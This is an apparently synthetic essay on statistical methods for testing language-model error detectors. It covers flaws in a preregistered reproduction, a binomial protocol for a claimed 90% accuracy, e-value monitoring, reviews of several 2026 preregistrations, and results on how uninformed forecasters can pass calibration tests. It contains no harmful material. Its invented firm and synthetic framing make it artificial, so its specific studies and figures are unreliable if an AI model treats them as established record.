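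The second researcher did not run six planned secondary analyses, including a check with three random seeds. Two runs of the main model on MATH-500 with different token limits provide a little indirect evidence of how results might vary across seeds. The runs gave the same answer to only 47.6% of the problems, but their accuracy gaps were similar, at 27.5 and 25.4 points. Individual verdicts are therefore less stable than the overall gap, though two runs are too few to measure how much the gap varies.

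The code for some of the later analyses, including the comparison with simpler scores, was still in a private repository when the paper appeared. Other researchers could check the registered analysis but could not yet repeat all the exploratory ones.

### Mistakes that the plan contained

Because the procedure was registered in advance, several of its faults stayed in place. The prompt told the models to put each step on its own line, but the registered rule recognised a new step only after a blank line. A model that followed the instruction exactly could therefore produce a trace that counted as a single step. The analysis excluded 185 of Mistral's 1,319 GSM8K problems because their traces had fewer than two usable steps. The second researcher kept the text of a sample of 100 Mistral traces, 14 of which had been excluded. Splitting at every new line would have given all 14 enough steps to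 be included.

The same rule also reduced the number of steps in the traces that remained in the study. In the sample, Mistral's traces had a median of two steps under the registered rule and eight when split at every line. For the main model on MATH-500, the medians were seven and 25. The procedure also capped each trace at eight steps, merging any later steps into the eighth. The number of rises depends on how many times entropy is measured, so these results apply to much coarser trajectories than the traces could have provided. The second researcher did not run some of the planned analyses, including a comparison of splitting rules.

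The 600-token limit cut off 36.0% of the main model's traces on MATH-500. In a sample of 50 problems, it cut off 58% of the reasoning model's traces, and 22% were still unfinished at 4,096 tokens. The token limit therefore partly explains the reasoning model's 34.0% accuracy on GSM8K and its place in the comparison between models. Zhao's 512-token limit may have caused the same problem. It cut off 45.0% of the main model's MATH-500 traces in the second researcher's set-up, and Zhao does not report how many it cut off in the original.

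Cut-off traces are unlikely to have caused the correlation between total fall and correctness that led H2 to fail on MATH-500. They could have contributed because an unfinished trace is likely to have high final entropy, and thus a small total fall, and is also more likely to belong to a hard problem that the model gets wrong. In an exploratory test, the second researcher repeated the run with a limit of 1,280 tokens, which left only 3.2% of the traces unfinished. The correlation did not shrink, with an interval of +0.423 to +0.568 compared with +0.342 to +0.489 in the registered run.

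A different fault could still be the cause. When a trace already ended with an answer, the five completions usually added nothing, so the program used the measurement from the previous step. In the sample of main-model traces, this happened for 65 of 67 finished traces and none of the 33 unfinished ones. "Final-step entropy" therefore means the entropy before the answer for almost all finished traces and the entropy at the cut-off for unfinished ones.

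The correctness label has another problem that favours final-step entropy. It records whether the most common answer among the last five completions is right, not whether the trace's own answer is, and the program computes final-step entropy from those same completions. If the five answers are 408, 408, 418, 398 and 428, the entropy is high and the label depends on an answer that appeared only twice. A different draw could easily have changed both the most common answer and the label. High entropy therefore predicts a "wrong" label partly because both come from the same scattered sample, even if the trace itself reached the right answer.

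The second researcher measured this effect on 100 MATH-500 problems by taking the label from the trace's own answer. The new label agreed with the original one on 85% of the problems. With the new label, the AUROC of final-step entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the AUROCs of the number of rises and the no-rise rule stayed at 0.660 and 0.541. Final-step entropy lost more than half of its advantage over the number of rises, and with 100 problems the rest could be due to chance. The correlation between total fall and correctness changed less, from +0.350 to +0.315, so the shared completions do not explain most of the failure of H2. Final-step entropy is still promising, but confirming its advantage would require a new registered test that takes its labels from the traces' own answers and lets nearly all traces finish.

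## Designing a test that a detector can fail

The reproduction of Zhao's detector could contradict the claim about magnitude because its plan specified in advance that a correlation outside ±0.10 would count against the claim. Most claims about detectors have no such threshold. The right basis for setting one depends on the kind of claim.

A falsifier for a formal guarantee has to test how the theorem is used, because bad results are evidence that its assumptions fail, not that its proof is wrong. Suppose the target is 90% coverage, with 1,000 calibration questions and 500 test questions. If the assumptions hold, measured coverage would be 85% or less in well under 1% of cases, given the Beta law and ordinary sampling error. A user who had set 85% as the falsifier in advance and then measured 83% could conclude that the new questions differ from the old ones, or that the code or the labels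 contain a fault.

No theorem supplies a number for a heuristic detector, so the claimant has to. "The detector is 90% right on accepted answers" is almost impossible to refute as it stands:

- If the detector fails on tax questions, its developer can reply that it was meant for mathematics. The claim needs a stated population.
- If it fails at a threshold of 0.80, someone may find that 0.85 would have worked. The claim needs a threshold.
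- A detector that accepts only the five easiest answers in a thousand may get all five right. The claim needs a minimum acceptance rate.
- If the model gets 92% of all questions right, accepting everything meets the claim. The claim needs a baseline, and a margin by which the detector must beat it.

### A protocol for "90% right on accepted answers"

Suppose an engineering firm wants to stop checking the answers that a detector accepts. The firm and its costs are invented, but the calculations would be the same for a real one. Before anyone sees a test question, the firm registers these rules:

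| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 90% of accepted answers are right, and the detector accepts at least 40% of answers |
| Population | Questions with a checkable answer that staff put to the model in November, without duplicates, in random order |
| Model and detector | One named model version at temperature 0.6; threshold 0.80; no changes and no access to test labels |
| Sample | One attempt per question, until the detector has accepted 500 answers or the firm has used 1,325 questions |
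| Labels | Two engineers grade the answer in the trace without seeing any score; a third settles disagreements |
| Baseline | The best of answer length, stated confidence and token probability on the calibration set; margin of 3 percentage points |
| Subgroups | Calculations, material properties, regulations and drawings; at least 80% right in each |
| Changed settings | Temperature 1.0; separately, 4 bits per number instead of 16 |
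| Exclusions | None after the model has answered; a missing score counts as a rejection, and an accepted answer that nobody can read counts as wrong |
| Ties | A score equal to the threshold passes; random draws settle ties at the baseline's cutoff, and the firm averages over 1,000 draws |

The verdict on accuracy comes from exact binomial limits. If every accepted answer had exactly a 90% chance of being right, 500 of them would include 462 or more right answers 4.0% of the time, and 438 or fewer 4.7% of the time. This gives three verdicts:

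- **Supported:** at least 462 right answers (92.4%).
- **Refuted:** at most 438 right answers (87.6%).
- **Inconclusive:** 439 to 461 right answers.

A detector that gets exactly 450 right has not shown that it is 90% right. Its one-sided 95% limits are 87.5% and 92.1%, so the result fits a detector that misses the target as well as one that exceeds it. The next table shows how often each verdict would occur:

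| True accuracy | Supported | Inconclusive | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Over 99% | Under 1% | 0% |
| 93% | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 90% | 4% | 91% | 5% |
| 88% | Under 1% | 59% | 41% |
| 85% | 0% | 4% | 96% |

A developer who expects an accuracy of 91% should therefore claim less than 90% or pay for a much larger test. After an inconclusive result, the firm must not add questions and apply the same limits again, because each repeated check is another chance to cross one of those limits.

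Continuing until the detector has accepted 500 answers fixes the sample size for these limits and also tests the acceptance rate. If the true rate were exactly 40%, the detector would have about a 4% chance of reaching 500 within 1,175 questions, and about the same chance of still being short of 500 after 1,325. Reaching 500 by question 1,175 supports this part of the claim. Falling short at question 1,325 refutes it and ends the test.

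The margin by which a detector must beat the baseline should depend on the detector's cost. Suppose the detector adds $0.24 of computing per question. At an acceptance rate of 40%, that is $0.60 per accepted answer. If an uncaught error costs the firm $20, the detector pays for itself only if it prevents at least 0.60 / 20 = 0.03 more errors per accepted answer than the free baseline, a difference of 3 percentage points in the error rate. Subhnil and colleagues' margin of 0.05 in AUROC served the same purpose, although an AUROC is harder to convert into money.

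For a fair comparison, the baseline accepts its 500 highest-scoring answers to the same questions. Suppose the detector gets 465 right and the baseline 441, a lead of 4.8 points. The 350 answers that both accept cancel out. Of the 150 that only the detector accepts, 129 are right, and of the 150 that only the baseline accepts, 105 are right. The standard error of the lead is

√(150 · 0.86 · 0.14 + 150 · 0.70 · 0.30) / 500 = 1.4 percentage points,

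so the one-sided 95% limits are 2.5 and 7.1 points. The accuracy claim has support, and the lead is clearly above zero, but the verdict on the margin is inconclusive because 3 lies between the limits. For an 80% chance of support at this sample size, the true lead would have to be about 6.5 points.

The firm calls the whole claim supported only if accuracy, acceptance rate and margin are all supported, and refuted if any one of them is refuted. Support needs no correction for multiple tests, because a false claim can be supported only if it passes a test it should fail. But the risks of wrongful refutation add up, and the total could approach 15% if all three true values were exactly at their limits. This is another reason to claim a little less than one expects.

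The firm judges each subgroup separately to decide where it may use the detector. Accuracy can be lower than 90% in some groups even when it is 90% overall, so the rule sets a floor of 80% for each group. The firm takes the first 100 accepted answers in each group and draws extra questions if a group has fewer. At most 13 errors support the claim that the group meets the floor, and at least 30 refute it. The cutoff for refuting is strict because testing four groups gives four chances of a false alarm. A group with a true accuracy of 90% would have 13 or fewer errors 88% of the time, but four such groups would all do so only 59% of the time.

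The changed-settings arm repeats the test with new traces and labels but keeps the old threshold and the cutoffs of 462 and 438. It changes temperature and precision separately, whereas Doula and Mühlhäuser's summary figures did not separate the two. If the detector fails at 4 bits, the firm learns that it must retest before its supplier switches to 4-bit precision.

The labeling rules matter as much as the binomial limits. If the engineers marked 2% of correct answers as wrong, a true accuracy of 90% would appear as 88.2%, and the chance of wrongly refuting the claim would rise from 5% to about 36%. Their grading should therefore be audited on a separate sample before the test.

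### Monitoring with e-values

The binomial limits are valid for a single check of 500 answers. A firm that keeps using the detector will want to keep checking it, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. The bank in the earlier example, which had a false alarm in about 3% of months, would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm over two years.

An e-value is a measure of evidence that allows a check after every answer. It is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. One way to get an e-value is to bet against the detector. Start with a stake of 1, and each time someone labels a randomly chosen accepted answer, multiply the stake by

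0.20 / 0.10 = 2 if the answer is wrong, and 0.80 / 0.90 = 8/9 if it is right.

These factors compare an error rate of 20% with the claimed limit of 10%. At a true error rate of 10%, the expected factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. At a lower error rate, it shrinks on average. Under Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that such a stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The firm can therefore check the stake after every label and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the test continues.

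With ten errors in 40 answers, the stake is 2¹⁰ × (8/9)³⁰ = 29.9, well above the alarm threshold. With five errors in 50 answers, it is 0.16. The answers need not be independent, as long as each one has at most a 10% chance of being wrong given everything that came before.

The choice of bet determines which error rates the firm will detect, and how quickly. At a true error rate of 20%, the alarm comes after about 75 labels on average. At 15%, it takes more than 750, and below about 14.5% the stake tends towards zero even if the claim is false. With a bet on 15%, using factors of 1.5 and 17/18, the firm would detect a 15% error rate after about 250 labels. It can split its stake between the two bets, because an average of e-values is also an e-value.

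Another problem is that a long good period delays the alarm when errors later increase. After 200 labels at an error rate of 5%, the stake is typically below one millionth. If the error rate then jumped to 20%, the alarm would take more than 400 further labels to sound. The firm can avoid this by resetting the stake to 1 every month. That creates twelve chances of a false alarm a year, so the threshold has to rise from 20 to 240 to keep the yearly risk at 5%. Detecting a 20% error rate then takes about 130 labels after a reset.

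A stake below 20 does not support the claim. To support it, a tester needs a bet in the other direction, for example one that multiplies the stake by 0.05 / 0.10 after a wrong answer and by 0.95 / 0.90 after a right one. If this stake reaches 20, it is evidence that the error rate is below 10%.

### Weak and strong preregistrations from 2026

A preregistered plan is of little use if no realistic result would count against the claim. Five papers from 2026 show how much preregistrations differ in this respect. All five involve choices that also arise when designing a detector test, though none of them tests an error detector.

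*The Randomness Floor* (Hryszko, 2026) measures how far the next-token probabilities of seven language models are from uniform. The measure is 1 − H / ln V, where H is the entropy and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and it is zero when every token is equally likely. One of the paper's eight preregistered "falsification tests" was whether the measure differs from zero. It did in every partition of 31,200 generated texts, but, as Hryszko acknowledges, any trained neural network should give this result. The summary of the eight tests reports p-values and effect sizes but no values that would have counted as failures. Hryszko names a harder test, comparing the models with the uneven word frequencies of ordinary language, but did not run it. Predicting that a detector's AUROC will be above 0.5 is a similarly easy test, because answer length alone will often achieve that.

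Failed predictions can also have too few consequences. In *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the errors caused by storing intermediate results with fewer bits in models that run each token through the same layers several times. Across 21 registrations, 60 of 176 criteria failed, but only five counted as falsified, because falsification required a separate condition. For example, they predicted that an index of how extreme the largest errors are would be below 1. It was 1.27, and the verdict was "fail (not falsified)".

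A gap between failure and falsification is reasonable if it reflects sampling error, like the difference between 438 and 462 right answers. It is too lenient if a theory can clearly miss its predictions without being counted as falsified. To their credit, Lu and colleagues list every failure and describe registration as an audit trail that does not rule out choices made after the results.

A plan also needs a date that others can trust. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, recorded predictions in files with timestamps and SHA-256 hashes, and describes these as "local records, not a third-party registry". A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so once the hash is public, others can detect later edits. But a hash in the researcher's own records cannot prove when the file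 was written, or that no other files held different predictions. A public registry dates the plan independently and makes it harder to hide alternatives.

The doubt about when the prediction was made matters little here, because a researcher has nothing to gain by backdating a prediction that failed. Fukushima predicted that groups of 32 language-model agents would stop settling on wrong answers as each agent read fewer of the others' messages, with the change coming at a reading limit of 0.435 ± 0.03. In 1,414 simulated discussions, wrong answers remained common at every limit tested, and Fukushima reports the prediction as rejected.

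The test could also have rejected a correct theory, because the predicted value applied to discussions of unlimited length and the experiment stopped after eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated the theory's rule for eight rounds, the simulation met the registered criterion only at 0.63. Running the planned analysis on simulated data in which the claim is true would have revealed this problem before registration. A detector's author can run the same check with invented labels.

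Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, registered numerical criteria for confirming or falsifying the claim that longer reasoning makes models worse at recognising questions that have no determinable answer. Confirmation required a probability above 95% that the effect had the predicted sign and an accuracy drop of more than six percentage points. A probability above 95% for the opposite sign would have falsified the theory. The drop was 17.3 points, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 25.5. The test could fail, but a true effect of zero would usually have met neither condition, so any number of null results could have left the theory unfalsified. Adding a rule that an interval entirely below six points refutes the claim would close this gap. Before the confirmatory data existed, Bogdan also decided that one of the original criteria would only be reported as an effect size, not used as a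 criterion. An amendment history and a list of departures from the plan let readers judge such changes.

The strongest of the five practices is to register a test designed to make the author's own rule fail. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when a small language model in training would learn to continue repeated sequences. The rule raised an alarm when a simpler mechanism that attends to the previous token appeared. To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn the ability, for example because their training text contained no repetition. The rule gave no false alarms in ten such runs.

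Howe then tested the rule in a setting where the mechanism would appear for another reason. He designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, and registered his expectation that the rule would fail. The rule gave false alarms in all ten runs in which the model could not learn the ability. In the same registration, Howe had fixed a stricter rule that also required early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour. This rule gave no false alarms in ten runs.

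Zero false alarms in ten is still weak evidence of safety, because the 95% upper limit for the false-alarm rate is 26%. Another of Howe's tests required nominal 90% forecast intervals to contain the true time in at least seven of ten runs. Intervals with only 60% coverage would pass that test 38% of the time. In two such tests, the intervals contained the true time in ten and nine of ten runs, well above the required seven. Howe's plans are in a public code repository, not a third-party registry.

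The same kind of attack works on detectors. A detector based on agreement should be tested on questions that have a popular wrong answer, such as "How many days were there in February 1900?" A detector that may depend on length should be tested on answers that a prompt has made longer or shorter without changing their content.

### Why someone who knows nothing can pass a calibration test

Registration stops people from changing a test once they have seen the results, but someone who knows the test can still design forecasts to pass it without learning anything about the events. Economists and statisticians have studied this problem with a model in which a forecaster, Bob, claims to know the probabilities of future outcomes and a tester, Alice, does not know them.

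In 1982, Philip Dawid proved that forecasts from the true probabilities eventually become calibrated, so a calibration test will not reject a forecaster who knows those probabilities. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who doesn't know them can also pass, whatever the outcomes. To do this, the forecaster has to choose forecasts partly at random and learn each outcome before making the next forecast.

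Bob can do this with a simple scheme. He states only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a tally for each value. If he has said 70% ten times and eight of those answers were right, the tally for 70% is 8 − 7 = +1. The tally for 0% can never be negative, and the tally for 100% can never be positive, so some pair of neighbouring values must have a tally of zero or more at the lower value and zero or less at the higher. Bob picks one of these two values at random, with odds that make the expected effects on their tallies nearly cancel, whether the next answer is right or wrong. In the long run, the gap between forecast and frequency is no larger than roughly the spacing of the values, which Bob can make as fine as he likes.

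Bob needs randomness because, if he followed a fixed rule, the outcomes could happen to be wrong whenever he said 50% or more and right whenever he said less. He would then never be calibrated.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts, uses only those forecasts and the outcomes, and passes an informed Bob with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof treats the test as a game between Bob and nature. Nature may choose at random among several processes that generate outcomes, but such a mixture is itself a process. If Bob knew the mixture, he could announce it and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. Bob therefore has a good reply to every strategy of nature. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that he has a single random strategy that works against all of them, with a pass probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes.

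Penalties do not separate informed forecasters from uninformed ones either. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, consider a contract that pays a forecaster for announcing probabilities and fines him if he fails the test. If the payment is $100, the fine is $1,000 and the chance of failing is 5%, he expects to gain $50 whether or not he is informed.

The result depends on what Alice knows about the outcomes and how many she sees. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, prove that an ignorant Bob can pass every finite test of this kind even if Alice knows that the outcomes are exchangeable. Infinite data do not help her without exchangeability, but when she has both, she can use Sandroni and Shmaya's test. It always passes an informed Bob, and no random strategy lets an ignorant Bob be sure of passing.

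The minimax argument also fails if a mixture of permitted processes is not itself permitted. Suppose Alice knows that the outcomes are independent and share one fixed frequency, and requires Bob to state that frequency before he sees any data. If a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 30% of the time or one that lands heads 70% of the time, no single frequency describes the mixture. If Bob guesses 50%, a long enough series of tosses will show that he is wrong.

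The engineering firm's protocol puts the developer in a similar position. The firm draws the questions at random, the detector never sees a test label, and the developer has to commit to an accuracy target. If the developer picks 90% without any knowledge, the test will usually support that claim only if the accuracy is above 90%. But a detector that always gives the same output could still meet the target if the model were right often enough, so the protocol also includes a baseline.

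Olszewski and Sandroni found another solution, in which Alice also examines what Bob would have forecast after outcomes that did not occur. An informed Bob always passes their test, and every random strategy fails it on a set of outcome sequences that is large in a topological sense, though such a set can still have a low probability. They also point out that for any finite list of processes, Bob can choose forecasts that are unlikely to be rejected under any process on the list. The test is therefore more important as a proof that a solution exists than as a practical tool.

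### Tests that compare forecasters

Comparing Bob with a second forecaster is more practical. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed cross-calibration in 2008, which checks the frequency of outcomes for every combination of forecasts. Suppose Bob gives all of 100 answers 70%, while Carol gives half of them 90% and the other half 50%:

| Bob's forecast | Carol's forecast | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
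| 70% | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| 70% | 50% | 50 | 25 |

Both are perfectly calibrated on their own. But among the answers where Carol says 90%, 90% are right, so Bob's 70% is wrong. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) explains that Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes this test whatever the others do. If such a forecaster takes part, an ignorant one has a chance of passing only under a topologically small set of processes.

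*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* instead compares forecasters by likelihood ratio, and the reasoning behind e-values shows why this works. If Carol's probability p is the true one and Bob states q, then multiplying a stake by Bob's probability for the actual outcome, divided by Carol's, gives an expected factor of

p · (q / p) + (1 − p) · (1 − q) / (1 − p) = 1.

By Ville's inequality, Bob has at most a 5% chance of ever leading Carol by a factor of 20, however he randomises. Carol's lead grows whenever their forecasts differ, and in the example it would typically reach a factor of 20 after about 30 answers.

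The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two forecasters' total log losses, so comparing a detector's log loss with a baseline's is already a test of this kind. The comparison shows that a detector is uninformative only if the baseline is informative. A detector that always outputs the model's overall accuracy would do at least as well as a baseline of random scores, but it would lose to recalibrated answer length wherever length predicts errors.
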